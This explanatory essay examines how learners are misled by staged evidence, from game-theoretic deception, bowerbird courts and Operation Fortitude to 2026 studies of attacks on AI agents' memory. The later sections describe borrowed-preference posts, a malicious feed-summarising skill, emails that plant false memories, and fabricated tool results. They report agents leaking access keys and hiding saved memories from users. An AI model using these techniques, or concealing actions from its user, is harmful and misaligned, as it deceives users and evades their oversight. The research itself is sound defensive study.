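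Even when people demonstrate their preferences honestly, their choices can fail to reveal the best option for the group. Suppose one person values three coffees at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle coffee gives the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would choose it for themselves. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a procedure in which the robot rewards people only for options they have not already chosen, so they choose in order of preference. The robot then gives more weight to the options they pick earlier. With M options, the ratio of the best possible total to the procedure's expected total grows no faster than √(M log M).

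### Followers who deceive a learning leader

Researchers who work on security patrols have studied a related deception. In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. A leader that doesn't know what the follower wants can try to learn it from the follower's responses, which gives the follower a reason to fake them.

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agency that can patrol only one of two conservation areas at a time. In some periods, a poacher gains 3 from a successful hunt in area 1 and 1/3 from one in area 2. In others, he gains 1 from a successful hunt in either area. He always loses 1 if caught. The agency considers the two kinds of period equally likely but cannot see the black-market prices that determine which kind it is in.

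If the agency knew that area 1 was the valuable one, it would patrol there three-quarters of the time, and the poacher would expect to gain nothing in either area. If it believed he valued the areas equally, it would split its time evenly between them. A poacher who values area 1 at 3 therefore behaves as if he valued both at 1. The agency then moves some patrols away from area 1, and he expects to gain 1 by hunting there.

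The agency can stop this with little loss. When a poacher appears to value both areas equally, it patrols area 1 very slightly more than area 2. A poacher who really values them equally will then hunt in area 2. An impostor would have to hunt there too and would expect to lose by it, so he stops pretending. On the paper's scale, the agency expects 0.25 if poachers never deceive it, 0 if it ignores their deception, and 0.2475 with this adjustment.

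Such policies are hard to find in larger games. Gan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can get even reasonably close to the best policy in general, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The calculation is manageable when there are only a few types of follower, or when the leader can randomise over its policies and insists on a policy that makes honesty the follower's best choice.

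The follower's problem is easier. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) show in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* that a follower can compute the most profitable false preferences in polynomial time, even when it can pretend to have any preferences. One of their examples works like a negotiation. Suppose the coffee agent and a supplier can share a gain of 1 from a contract, and the supplier could earn 0.1 elsewhere. If the supplier honestly accepts any offer of at least 0.1, the agent learns to offer 0.1 and keeps 0.9. If the supplier instead refuses everything below 0.9 while the agent is learning, the agent offers 0.9. The supplier's proportional gain from pretending grows as its real alternative gets worse, with no upper limit.

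A follower could reveal that it is pretending if it gives answers that no possible set of preferences would produce. Birmpas and colleagues find that it can avoid this without giving up any of the gain.

### The price of keeping up an act

The supplier lost nothing by refusing because the agent's offers were only questions. If each offer had been for a real week's contract, the supplier would have lost 0.4 every time it turned down 0.5 in favour of the 0.1 it could earn elsewhere. In *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier work made deception look too easy by leaving out such losses. They describe earlier models as ones in which the follower simply reports a false profile. This description is a little unfair to Gan and colleagues, whose poacher still has to hunt where his false type would, although their model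 does ignore losses during the learning period.

In the model of Araldo and colleagues, a public authority pays people to make greener choices, and pays more to those who need more persuading. A keen cyclist gets nothing for cycling, so she has a reason to pass as a driver. The authority assigns her whichever profile makes her record most probable, and uses nothing else to judge her, so she has to leave her bicycle at home to be taken for a driver.

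Her advantage from pretending is the gain from higher payments minus the cost of making choices she does not like. Araldo and colleagues prove a limit on the gain at her t-th choice:

gain ≤ R × √((t − 1) × D / 2)

R is how much better off the highest payment would leave her than the lowest, given that she keeps acting like a driver. D measures how differently cyclists and drivers choose, and is zero if they choose alike. At the first choice, the authority has seen nothing and she gains nothing. After that, the limit rises with the square root of the number of choices it has seen. If pretending costs her at least C per choice, it cannot pay at any choice for which:

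t < 1 + (2/D) × (C/R)²

She can gain less when the two profiles are harder to tell apart, so an authority that is slow to recognise profiles is also harder to fool. But a similar profile is easier to imitate, because she has to make fewer choices she doesn't want.

Araldo and colleagues tested the model in a simulation based on real trips in London. They fitted three profiles, which favoured cycling, public transport and driving respectively. Without payments, people with the cycling profile cycled on 52% of trips and those with the driving profile on less than 4%. The authority did best by paying the cyclist nothing, the public transport user £0.15 and the driver £0.91 per cycling trip. The table gives the average results over 18 trips for a cyclist who posed as a driver.

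| How the authority learns the profile | Gain | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the false profile at once | £10.04 | £0 | +£10.04 |
| Infers it from her choices | £0.49 | £3.36 | −£2.87 |

For these profiles, R is about £0.047, C £0.175 and D 1.12, so the formula rules out a profit for the first 25 choices. Pretending would not be profitable later either, because even complete success would gain her no more than R per trip, which is less than C.

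The deterrent is so strong partly because the authority pays people for cycling. Someone posing as a driver cycles on only about 5% of her trips, so she rarely collects the money she is lying to get. Nina, by contrast, can enjoy a lighter office order every day while she keeps up her act.

The model also limits how cleverly people can cheat. It assumes that the cyclist adopts one false profile and sticks to it, on the grounds that people do not make elaborate plans, but an AI agent that booked her trips might. It also assumes that she discovers how pleasant a trip was only after choosing it. A real cyclist can see that it is raining before she chooses, so she could do most of her pretending on days when she would have driven anyway.

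### Exaggerating in order to be understood

People who want the learner to know their true preferences also have reasons to behave unnaturally. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard cooperative game between one person and one robot. It proves that acting as if the robot were not there, which ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes people do, is not always the person's best strategy.

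In their example, a woman can make two office supplies in any combination of paperclips and staples. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she considered only her own output, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expected her to act this way would conclude only that she preferred staples, perhaps strongly, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead acts out a slightly false preference by making one of each, she loses 0.02, but the robot concludes that she likes both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total.

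Once the robot allows for this, she makes one of each whenever her value for a paperclip is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A person who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then compared natural and instructive demonstrations on a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. In one case, the natural demonstration was to go straight to the best spot and stay there, so the robot learned little about other locations. The instructive demonstration included a visit to another good area, and the robot inferred a much more accurate map of what the person valued. Across the experiment, the robot collected more reward after instructive demonstrations. The researchers conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach this way.

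People may also act unnaturally to steer a system whose goals differ from theirs. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users of a platform built to keep them engaged for as long as possible. A rational part of each user decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive part decides for how long.

In one of Shirali's examples, someone wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose that calm music is worth 10 to her each time and the singer 8, that she listens to the singer for twice as long, and that the platform plays the singer by default because most of its other users want that. To change what it plays, she has to turn down songs she would enjoy. This costs her 8 now and gains her 2 each time afterwards. In Shirali's model, it is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead:

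effective horizon > value of calm music ÷ (value of calm music − value of the singer)

Here her horizon must be longer than 10/2 = 5 steps. If she is less patient than that, she accepts the singer every time, as the platform wants.

A button that lets her show disinterest for a small penalty would help. If pressing it lowers her payoff by 1, the required horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5, because she can press it and still listen to almost half of the singer's songs. Shirali assumes that the platform already knows how each type of user behaves, so these figures leave out the time the platform would need to learn what a refusal means. Shirali cites empirical work by Haupt and colleagues and by Cen and colleagues as evidence that people do exaggerate how they differ from other users.

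### Why not punish unnatural behaviour?

The coffee agent might try to deter people like Nina by giving less weight to anyone whose drinking looks exaggerated. This would also penalise people who are trying to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an approximate formula for a good instructive demonstration, which maximizes:

own reward − η × (distance from the feature totals that would teach the robot correctly)²

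The number η represents how much the person cares about teaching. Fickinger and colleagues use a formula of the same form for a manipulator with a stake in her own demonstration. The only difference is the target, which she adjusts to offset what other people have shown. When there are no other people, the two targets are the same. A rule against departing from natural behaviour would therefore apply equally to the woman who made one paperclip and one staple and to someone trying to shift the average.

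The rule would also penalise Shirali's listener for refusing songs she likes, although refusal is the main way she can tell the platform what she wants. And it would treat an employee as a liar even if they really do drink only light roast.

A test that looks for unnatural behaviour would miss a skilled impostor. The poacher who pretends to value both areas equally behaves exactly as one who really does. A false preference can even benefit the learner. Gan and colleagues describe a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the follower acts as if it liked mutual cooperation more than it does. This reassures the leader enough to cooperate, and both end up better off.

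The agent might learn more from how someone's behaviour responds to other people's. A teacher's target depends on her own preferences, while a manipulator's also depends on what her colleagues have shown. If Nina switches from 60% to 80% light roast just after Omar's habits appear on a shared screen, she may be trying to offset his influence on the agent, or Omar may have finished the dark roast.

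## What do deceptive displays by animals and armies show?

Some animals arrange scenes for an observer without working out what will benefit them, unlike the senders in signalling models. Biologists have rearranged those scenes to see how the animals respond. The closest natural parallel to the planted coffee bags is the court of the great bowerbird, a pigeon-sized bird from northern Australia.

### The bowerbird's court

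The male great bowerbird builds a tunnel of sticks, called the avenue, that opens onto a cleared court. He covers the court with stones, shells and bones, mostly grey and white. A visiting female stands inside the avenue and watches him display at its entrance, so he can predict where she will see the court from. *Great bowerbirds create theaters with forced perspective when seen by their audience* (Endler, Endler and Doerr, 2010) showed that males put small objects near the avenue and larger ones further away.

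How large an object looks depends on its size divided by its distance. A pebble 1 cm wide seen from 30 cm fills the same angle as a bone 3 cm wide seen from 90 cm, about 1.9 degrees. On ordinary ground, stones look smaller as they get further away, which helps a viewer judge depth. The male bowerbird weakens that cue by placing larger objects further from the viewer. Yong (2012) explains in *Male bowerbirds use forced perspective architecture to get more sex* that the court looks smaller than it is if bowerbirds see as humans do. In that case, the male may also look bigger.

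Endler and colleagues reversed the arrangement at some bowers, putting the large objects in front. The males restored their size gradients within three days, and after two weeks the courts differed little from the originals. In *Male great bowerbirds create forced perspective illusions with consistently different individual quality* (2012), Kelley and Endler improved the arrangement at 25 bowers. The males also undid these changes within three days, each returning to his earlier standard. The differences between males persisted through the breeding season and into the next one.

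Kelley and Endler (2017), in *How do great bowerbirds construct perspective illusions?*, moved every object off the main court at 14 bowers and filmed the males' repairs. The males returned the first object after 45 minutes on average. At the ten bowers where the cameras gave clear measurements, the first ten objects already formed a gradient about as good as the old one. The males began with the area near the avenue, mostly in the female's direct line of sight. After 72 hours, they had returned only about half the objects.

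The arrangement also seems to affect mating. Kelley and Endler (2012), in *Illusions promote mating success in great bowerbirds*, found that males whose courts looked more regular from inside the avenue mated more often. How regular the court looked from there explained much more of the difference in mating success than the steepness of the gradient on the ground did. This is a correlation, and *Comment on "Illusions promote mating success in great bowerbirds"* (2012) disputes it, arguing that the statistics were inadequate, that the study wrongly excluded important data, and that it ignored other features of the display that explain mating success.

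The male bowerbird shapes what the female hears as well as what she sees. In *Acoustic effects complement visual displays of Great Bowerbird bowers*, Endler, Meehan and colleagues (2024) played standard sounds from different points on the court and recorded them where the female's head would be. The sound was loudest when it came from the avenue entrance, where males usually display, and the objects on the court strengthened some frequencies and weakened others. The avenue also hides most of the male, so the female sees only his head and whatever he holds in his bill as they pass the entrance. If she checked what she saw against what she heard, the check would not be independent, because the male shaped both.

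### Does the court deceive, or does it show skill?

Nobody has established what the female perceives. Santacà, Agrillo and Miletto Petrazzini (2021), in *The Challenge of Illusory Perception of Animals*, regard the bowerbird as the only direct field evidence of an animal using a visual illusion. But Barton Anderson, a vision researcher quoted by Yong, considers it an open question what matters about the courts and why. An even background might make the male and his coloured objects easier to see, which would involve no false belief. A regular court might also show that a male is mentally sharp, or good at stealing objects and guarding them from thieves, in which case a female could misjudge the court's size and still choose the right mate.

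In *Illusions vary because of the types of decorations at bowers* (2015), Doerr and Endler tested whether males differ in skill at arranging decorations. They paired 18 males and swapped the decorations within each pair. The new gradients resembled those at the bowers the decorations came from, so they concluded that males differed in the objects available to them and not in their skill at arranging them. In their 2017 paper, Kelley and Endler point out that the swap was between an area where objects varied widely in size and one where they were mostly snail shells of about the same size, which even a skilled male could not arrange into a steep gradient. They cite an unpublished follow-up in which males received objects with a similar range of sizes and built courts much like their old ones.

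A male's location may affect other parts of the display too. The University of Exeter's *City birds dazzle females with borrowed human items* reports that males in the city of Townsville had about 90 decorations on average, many of them glass and plastic, while rural males had about 20. A female who took a large collection as a sign of effort might be responding to how much rubbish was nearby, though the researchers did not test what females preferred.

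The improved courts raise a problem for both explanations. If females prefer regular courts, a male should keep an improvement that somebody else makes to his. In *Males stick to their individual style for luring the ladies* (2012), Endler could think of no drawback that would prevent this, since most of the effort goes into carrying the objects to the bower and rearranging them takes little. Kelley and Endler suggest that males may follow an internal template, or a rule of thumb about where objects of each size belong. If so, the court could reflect something stable about its owner even though a better arrangement would take almost no effort. A coffee supplier, which has no such habit, would adopt a more convincing way to fill the bin if somebody showed it one.

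On this evidence, the male controls what the female sees and probably benefits from doing so. It is unclear whether she is wrong about anything that matters to her.

### Bluffing with a soft shell

Mantis shrimps provide a clearer case of deception. These crustaceans compete for holes in rock and coral, and many species fight with clubs that can kill an opponent. A resident often threatens an intruder by rearing up and spreading its clubs. After moulting, however, its shell is soft for several days, and it cannot strike without injuring itself.

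In 1983, Steger and Caldwell published an experiment in which hard-shelled intruders approached resident stomatopods in a small arena. Mykietiak (2010) reports in *Best Annotated Bibliography 2009* that newly moulted, soft-shelled residents used the threat display in 15 of 17 trials and always fled when an intruder attacked anyway. Hard-shelled residents used the display in only 4 of 19 trials, since they tended to attack at once. *Deception in Stomatopods*, a hobbyist's account of this research, adds that soft residents that did not threaten were more likely to be hurt and driven out. The bluffers threatened intruders of their own size or smaller and usually abandoned the hole to much larger ones.

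In these trials, a threat was about four times as likely from a soft resident as from a hard one (88% against 21%). It may seem strange that intruders ever retreated, but most residents at any given time are not newly moulted. Suppose that one in ten is soft. A threat then raises the odds that the resident is soft from 1 to 9 to about 4 to 9, or a probability of 32%. If a hard resident would always win a fight and a soft one would always flee, the intruder should attack only when:

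chance of a soft resident × value of the hole > chance of a hard resident × harm from losing

With a 32% chance of a bluff, attacking is worthwhile only if the harm from losing would be less than about half the value of the hole. A blow from a hard club can be fatal, so the intruder does better to leave. If half of all residents were soft, a threat would have an 81% chance of being a bluff, and attacking would be worthwhile unless the harm from losing were more than four times the value of the hole. Milius writes in *Science News* that cheating can't become too common "or victims wise up". Bluffing can therefore last when bluffers are rare, or when testing them is very dangerous.

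The bluffers may be the weakest animals rather than a random selection of the population. The University of Rochester describes a model by Eldridge Adams and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons in which both the strongest and the weakest animals make threats, yet the threats remain useful. Animals of middling strength don't threaten, because a threat exposes them to more risk than it is worth. The weakest accept that risk because losing their shelter could be even worse.

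Male fiddler crabs bluff for much longer than a few days. A male has one enormous claw, which he fights with and waves to attract females. If he loses it, he grows another that is about as long but lighter and weaker. Patricia Backwell and colleagues reported in 2000 that, in *Uca annulipes*, neither rivals nor females appeared to distinguish regrown claws from originals by sight. As many as 44% of males in a population had a regrown claw. In 2009, Simon Lailvaux, Leeann Reaney and Backwell measured strength in another species, *Uca mjoebergi*. The size of an original claw predicted how hard it could squeeze and how well its owner resisted being pulled from a tunnel, but the size of a regrown claw predicted neither.

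A share as high as 44% is possible partly because a rival can learn more about a claw only by fighting, and more than half of the claws it meets are still as strong as they look. Santacà and colleagues also cite indirect evidence that male fiddler crabs influence which neighbours they have, in a way that may make the males look more attractive by comparison.

### Signals and indices

An original claw is good evidence of strength because the same growth that makes it large also makes it strong. A regrown claw may be large without being strong. The political scientist Robert Jervis studied similar evidence in relations between states in his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*. He calls a statement or action a *signal* if its meaning depends on an understanding between the parties, as with a diplomatic note. A deceiver can send a signal as easily as an honest state can.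 An *index* is behaviour that the observer believes is tied to the other side's real abilities or intentions, so the behaviour itself seems to be evidence of them.

The biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper use "index" more strictly in their 2003 book *Animal Signals*, to mean a signal that cannot be faked because its strength is physically tied to the quality it shows. Their example is a tiger that scratches a tree as high up as it can reach. A small tiger cannot leave a high mark, even if it would gain by doing so. The physical limit keeps the signal honest, so it does not need the waste of a *handicap*.

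Jervis defines an index by what the observer believes, so an index in his sense can be false. An actor that learns which behaviour its observers trust can start to stage that behaviour for them. The coffee bags lost value as evidence in this way once the supplier found out about the camera. If the driver fills the bin in a random half of all weeks, the chance of a dark-heavy bin rises from 80% to 90% in an office that prefers dark roast and from 20% to 60% in one that prefers light. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 4 to 1.5.

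The height of a tiger's scratch mark on a tree would still indicate the tiger's size even if tigers knew that observers measured it, because knowing this would not make a small tiger taller. A small tiger might stand on a fallen log to scratch higher, though, so the observer also has to see the ground beneath the tree.

One display can combine a signal that is easy to fake with one that may be harder to fake. When a mantis shrimp spreads its clubs, it exposes a coloured spot on each limb. *Differences in signal contrast and camouflage among different colour variations* cites findings that, in one species, animals with darker spots have more effective weapons and opponents take the darkness into account. Diet may affect both the pigment and the weapon. A soft-shelled animal can still spread its clubs, but it may have no quick way to darken the spots.

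### Operation Fortitude

Military planners, unlike a crab, can stage many kinds of evidence together. In 1944, German commanders expected the Allies to invade France and thought the most likely place was the Pas de Calais, where the English Channel is narrowest. The Allies planned to land in Normandy. Their deception plan, Operation Fortitude, used feigned threats against Norway in its northern part and the Pas de Calais in its southern part. The southern part was also meant to persuade the Germans, after the Normandy landings began on 6 June, that a larger attack was still to come.

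The threat to Calais came from the First United States Army Group, supposedly gathering in south-east England under George Patton, a general the Germans respected. It combined invented divisions with real ones that later went to Normandy.

| Channel | What the Allies arranged | What the Germans could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Spies | Double agents run by MI5, the British security service, reported troops and movements in the south-east | Whether they had any loyal agent in Britain |
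| Radio | Signals units imitated the traffic between headquarters and their divisions | Whether there were troops around the transmitters |
| Harbours and rivers | Workers assembled dummy landing craft from canvas and steel tubing | How the craft looked close up, since Allied fighters kept most reconnaissance aircraft away |
| Air raids | Bombers attacked the Pas de Calais heavily as well as Normandy | Which raids were preparing for a landing |

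These channels supported one another. A spy could report a division's badge in a Kent town, German radio operators could pick up the division's transmissions from the same area, and an aerial photograph could show craft in a nearby harbour. An analyst who treated the three as independent and gave each a likelihood ratio of 3 would multiply the odds of a real army by 27. But the planners worked from a single story and would have produced all three whether or not the army existed, so the correct multiplier was close to 1.

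Allied codebreakers read many German messages, so the planners could also see what the Germans believed and where the story needed support.

After the war, Roger Hesketh, one of the planners, compared German intelligence records with the Allied cover story and gave the double agents most of the credit for the deception. The best known was Juan Pujol García, code-named Garbo, who had invented a network of informants. On 9 June, he told the Germans that Normandy was a diversion and that Patton's forces had not moved. German commanders stopped armoured reinforcements heading for Normandy and kept strong forces near Calais for weeks.

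Historians disagree about how much of this Fortitude caused. The Germans had expected an attack on Calais from the start, so the Allies only had to sustain that belief, which was easier than creating it. A supplier would have the same advantage if the agent already believed its coffee was popular.

### What carries over to an AI learner

The bowerbird's arrangement works because the female watches from a known place. A fixed camera above a recycling bin gives a stager the same advantage, because only what is in the frame has to be arranged. Twelve dark-roast bags on top are enough to suggest a preference for dark roast if the camera cannot see the light-roast bags underneath. A person who walked past the kitchen at different times of day would be harder to prepare for.

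A stager also benefits from knowing how the observer decides. The Allies had to break codes to learn how German analysts interpreted their evidence. A bowerbird has no copy of the female to practice on, but a supplier might be able to buy the same coffee agent, test hundreds of arrangements on it in private and use whichever one produced the largest order.

An AI learner may also fail to notice that several kinds of evidence come from one party. Suppose the supplier fills the bin, provides the delivery records and runs a tasting survey for the staff. The coffee agent would then have three sources that agree, much as German intelligence did. The German analysts knew that the Allies had every reason to deceive them, but general suspicion was not enough to protect them. They needed at least one source that the Allies did not control, and a source independent of the supplier would help the coffee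 agent in the same way.

The supplier's bluff differs from these cases in other ways. An intruder that tests a mantis shrimp's threat may die, whereas the coffee agent can test its conclusion by asking a few people what they drink. If the agent asks, the supplier's bluff should be much less durable. But the supplier also risks less than the mantis shrimp. It may lose a customer if someone catches the driver with the bags, but it loses only the bags if nobody knows who left them.

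Animals that respond to displays have also had many generations to adapt to them. Females that choose badly leave fewer descendants, which limits how misleading a common display can become. Nothing comparable corrects a coffee agent unless its designers discover its mistakes, and thousands of copies may make the same mistake on the same day.

Finally, a female bowerbird is judging the male who built the court, and she can compare him with rivals who have built their own. Females of the related satin bowerbird visit several males repeatedly before choosing. The coffee agent, however, is meant to learn about the staff, who may not have built any display. A supplier's display can therefore have no competition even in an office where almost everyone prefers light roast.

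## How easily are today's AI agents misled about what their users want?

In laboratory tests published in 2026, attackers often got AI agents to act on preferences their users did not have. The tests closest to staging used true statements about somebody else. Others used hidden instructions, or software the user had installed without knowing what it did. None used arranged objects such as empty coffee bags.

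Most of the attacks targeted the agent's memory. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works for someone over several weeks needs a *memory system*, a program that writes notes after each task and looks up relevant ones before the next. A note such as "the user prefers dark roast" can affect which coffee the agent orders long after it has lost the evidence behind the note.

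### True preferences, wrong person

Agents now share experiences on platforms built for them, such as Moltbook, where one agent might recommend a weather service that its owner likes. Bu and colleagues tested what happens when another agent reads such a recommendation. In their attack, a post quotes a conversation in which the publishing agent's owner states a preference. The reading agent's memory system often records the preference as its own user's, even though the platform labels the post with the publisher's name, the owner does hold the preference, and the post contains no instructions.

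The researchers ran the experiment on a simulated platform, where each agent read the posts and then handled 500 requests about jobs, housing, shopping, research papers and the weather. For each request, it could choose among ten similar tools, one of which belonged to the attacker. An agent that had not read the posts would pick the attacker's tool about one time in ten.

Agents that had read the posts picked it 92% of the time, averaged across five memory systems and six models, two each from the DeepSeek V4, Qwen3.8 and GPT-5.6 families. In a second version, another borrowed preference gave the agent a reason to pass sensitive information, such as a phone number or an access key, to the tool. Agents did so 70% of the time on average. The two GPT-5.6 models leaked the information in 18% to 66% of cases, depending on the memory system, and the other four models in 68% to 97%.

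Ordinary advertising also steered the agents' choices. When the attacker's tool was advertised with exaggerated claims, agents chose it 74% of the time on average. With the GPT-5.6 models, these claims worked more often than the borrowed preference in nine of ten combinations of model and memory system. But advertising led agents to leak sensitive information only 8% of the time, and never with the GPT-5.6 models. Agents seem to take a false belief about what the user wants as permission to do things that advertising would not get them to do.

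The attack works because "the user" means different people in different conversations. In the quoted conversation, it means the publishing agent's owner. To work that out, the memory system has to identify the publisher and then whom it serves. Instead, the memory system usually takes "the user" to mean the person it serves itself, as in its own conversations.

Bu and colleagues traced 125 posts through three of the memory systems to see whom the stored notes credited with the preference.

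| Memory system | Own user | Own user, but with the publisher named | Publisher or its owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 78% | 4% | 18% |
| A-MEM | 76% | 16% | 9% |
| Hindsight | 99% | 0% | 1% |

When an agent later retrieved a note that wrongly attributed the stranger's preference to the agent's own user, it chose the attacker's tool 93% to 96% of the time. When the note was correctly attributed, the agent chose that tool only 8% or 9% of the time, which is no more than chance. Knowing that a stranger liked the tool therefore had no visible effect on the agents' choices, and the errors came from mistaking the stranger's preference for the user's.

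Bu and colleagues tested whether the memory systems had misunderstood whose preference it was or had only recorded it carelessly. They had the systems label each note as belonging to "my owner" or "other". A-MEM and Hindsight chose "my owner" every time, and Mem0 did so for 92% of notes, so the systems had misunderstood.

Plainer posts caused much less confusion. Mem0 attributed more than 90% of the notes correctly when the post presented the preference as the publishing agent's own, or reported the owner's preference without quoting a conversation. But three other document formats that quoted or summarised the owner's wishes also misled the memory systems, steering between 51% and 100% of choices depending on the format and the system.

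A filter for malicious content offers little protection because the posts contain no lies or commands. A GPT-5.6 model reviewed five of them and judged them all harmless, but it flagged all five posts from an older attack that disguises the attacker's text as trusted information, such as the user's own instructions.

Reminding the memory system who was speaking worked better. Before each update, the researchers added a short notice that named the current user and the post's publisher and said that any "user" in a quotation was someone else. The table shows how often agents then chose the attacker's tool.

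| Memory system | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97% | 6% |
| LangMem | 98% | 12% |
| Hindsight | 80% | 32% |
| Mem0 | 98% | 55% |
| MemOS | 99% | 57% |

The average fell from 94% to 32%. This test used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in a single run of 110 requests for each memory system. The attacker's posts stayed the same, so the results don't show how well the reminder would work against an attacker who knew about it.

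The attack fits the definition of staging because the attacker puts something real where the agent will see it and gains when the agent draws a false conclusion about its user. In the coffee office, the supplier might pin up a photograph of another firm's bin, clearly labelled with that firm's name, and the agent would count the bags in the photograph as ones its own staff had used.

This attack is easier to defeat than planted bags because of the label. An agent that read the label correctly would not need to suspect anybody, whereas nothing on a planted bag shows who put it there. The 92% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often planted bags would work. The simulated platform also had little competing material, with only one discussion per topic, made up of a post and eight comments.

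### Ordinary comments and a biased summariser

A busy social media feed contains far more text, so a single opinion may get lost in it. In *MEMORY Wins All*, written for a 2027 conference, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2027) study an agent that summarises such feeds for its owner every day. The attacker posts comments that favour one side, such as one brand over another. These read like anyone else's comments and contain no instructions.

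The attacker also publishes a *skill*, an add-on with instructions for an agent on how to do a particular job, in this case summarising feeds. The user installs it because it does the job. But the skill also detects the attacker's comments by a hidden statistical pattern in their wording and saves them to the agent's memory in a form the agent is likely to consult later.

The researchers tested this on OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own computer. They asked it for product recommendations and for opinions on celebrity rumours, political issues and public figures. With six smaller models, the answers favoured the attacker's side 18% of the time on average when the memory was clean, and 98% after the attack. With GPT-5.5, the figure rose from 42% to 91%.

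They then removed parts of the attack to see which ones mattered, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows how often the answers favoured the attacker's side.

| What the attacker used | Brands | Celebrity rumours | Politics | Public figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean memory) | 27% | 45% | 8% | 6.5% |
| Comments alone | 22% | 6% | 3% | 13% |
| Comments, with a skill that selects them | 83% | 14% | 85% | 84.5% |
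| The same, with notes written to be consulted later | 100% | 99% | 98% | 100% |

Comments alone worked no better for the attacker than a clean memory, except on public figures, where the gain was small. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the many ordinary comments in the feed. The attack succeeded almost entirely because of the skill. In the coffee example, this would be like the supplier planting bags and also persuading the office to install a camera that photographs only bags with a secret mark. The comments are a form of staging, but the skill tampers with how the agent selects its evidence.

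Seo and colleagues think an attacker without the skill might still succeed by posting enough comments to dominate a feed, but their results do not show how many comments that would take.

Getting the skill onto a user's computer might not be difficult. The skill passed all eight security scanners the researchers tried and the official review for OpenClaw's skill registry. A filter that looks for hidden instructions flagged only 7 of the attacker's 7,000 comments, but it caught all 7,000 when the researchers added an explicit instruction to each.

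The planted notes concerned brands and public figures rather than the user, but they still affected how well the agent represented the user's views. The researchers had agents draft emails for users who had stated an opinion opposed to the planted one. GPT-5.5's drafts weakened the user's opinion in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the topic.

Agents resisted more when they already knew something about the subject. Seo and colleagues planted notes about 200 well-known conspiracy claims concerning historical events. Notes that supported the claims succeeded 28% of the time, but the success rate rose to 63% when invented names replaced the recognisable ones. Notes that rejected the claims succeeded every time. An agent's general knowledge is unlikely to include what a particular office likes to drink, so agents may put up little resistance to false notes about personal preferences.

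### Emails that plant false memories

Other attacks do use instructions. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether text in a single email from a stranger could induce an agent that reads a user's inbox to save a false fact or preference to its memory. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the memory, gave the user no sign of this in its reply, and acted on the memory in a later session.

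The researchers wrote the emails with a language model that they had trained by trial and error against their own imitation of a personal agent. The attacker could not see the real agent's response or send a second email. The table gives success rates for 56 false memories that the researchers had kept out of training.

| Model | Agent checks email in the background | User asks the agent to check email |
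|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 71% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 79% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 48% |

Five cruder, handwritten emails that asked the agent to save the memory and not mention it never succeeded with GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. These models' resistance to obvious instructions was therefore little indication of how they would handle more skilful ones.

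The figure for MiniMax-M2.5 is low because the model often failed to hide what it had done, not because it was cautious. When the user asked about email, it saved the false memory 98% of the time, but it often revealed this by including its reasoning in the reply.

The rates also depend on how Zhang and colleagues chose their cases. They began with 200 candidates, kept the 108 in which writing the false memory directly into an agent's files changed its behaviour, and took the 56 test cases from those. The results therefore show how often an email can plant a false memory already known to change an agent's behaviour, and they probably overstate the effect of an arbitrary one.

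Asking the agent to report what it had checked and done made the attack much easier to notice. With GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 2%. But the agent still saved the false memory 68% of the time, so the user would have to read the report and delete the entry.

A false memory may also multiply. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) track malicious instructions through long series of tasks, some with up to 60 sessions. They insert the instruction once, in a single tool result, and then let the agent continue its ordinary work. All five memory systems they tested with GPT-5.6 Luna were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. Refining the instruction for a particular memory system increased the attack's success by about 2% to 31%.

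Yang and colleagues distinguish *persistence*, in which the original note stays in memory, from *propagation*, in which the agent's later work produces new notes that also contain the attacker's content. Suppose a false note leads the coffee agent to order dark roast, and the memory system then records that the office ordered dark roast as usual. The agent now has a second note that seems to support the first and would remain if the first were deleted.

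Both sets of experiments use hidden instructions, like the small type on the supplier's bags, rather than staging. A filter that removed every instruction would stop these attacks. The results still matter for staging because a false preference in memory can have the same later effects however it got there.

### Fabricated search results

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closer to a staged world in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* Their system, POTEMKIN, named after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built, replaces some of the results an agent gets from its tools with fabrications. The five models tested date from 2024, so the success rates are now mainly of historical interest.

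In one series of tests, agents judged whether factual claims were true after retrieving ten passages about each. Without any false passages, 8% of their verdicts were wrong. One false passage raised the error rate to 40%, three to 56%, and five to 58%. These rates exclude cases in which the agent declined to give a verdict. With five false passages, error rates ranged from 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 76% for Qwen2.5-72B.

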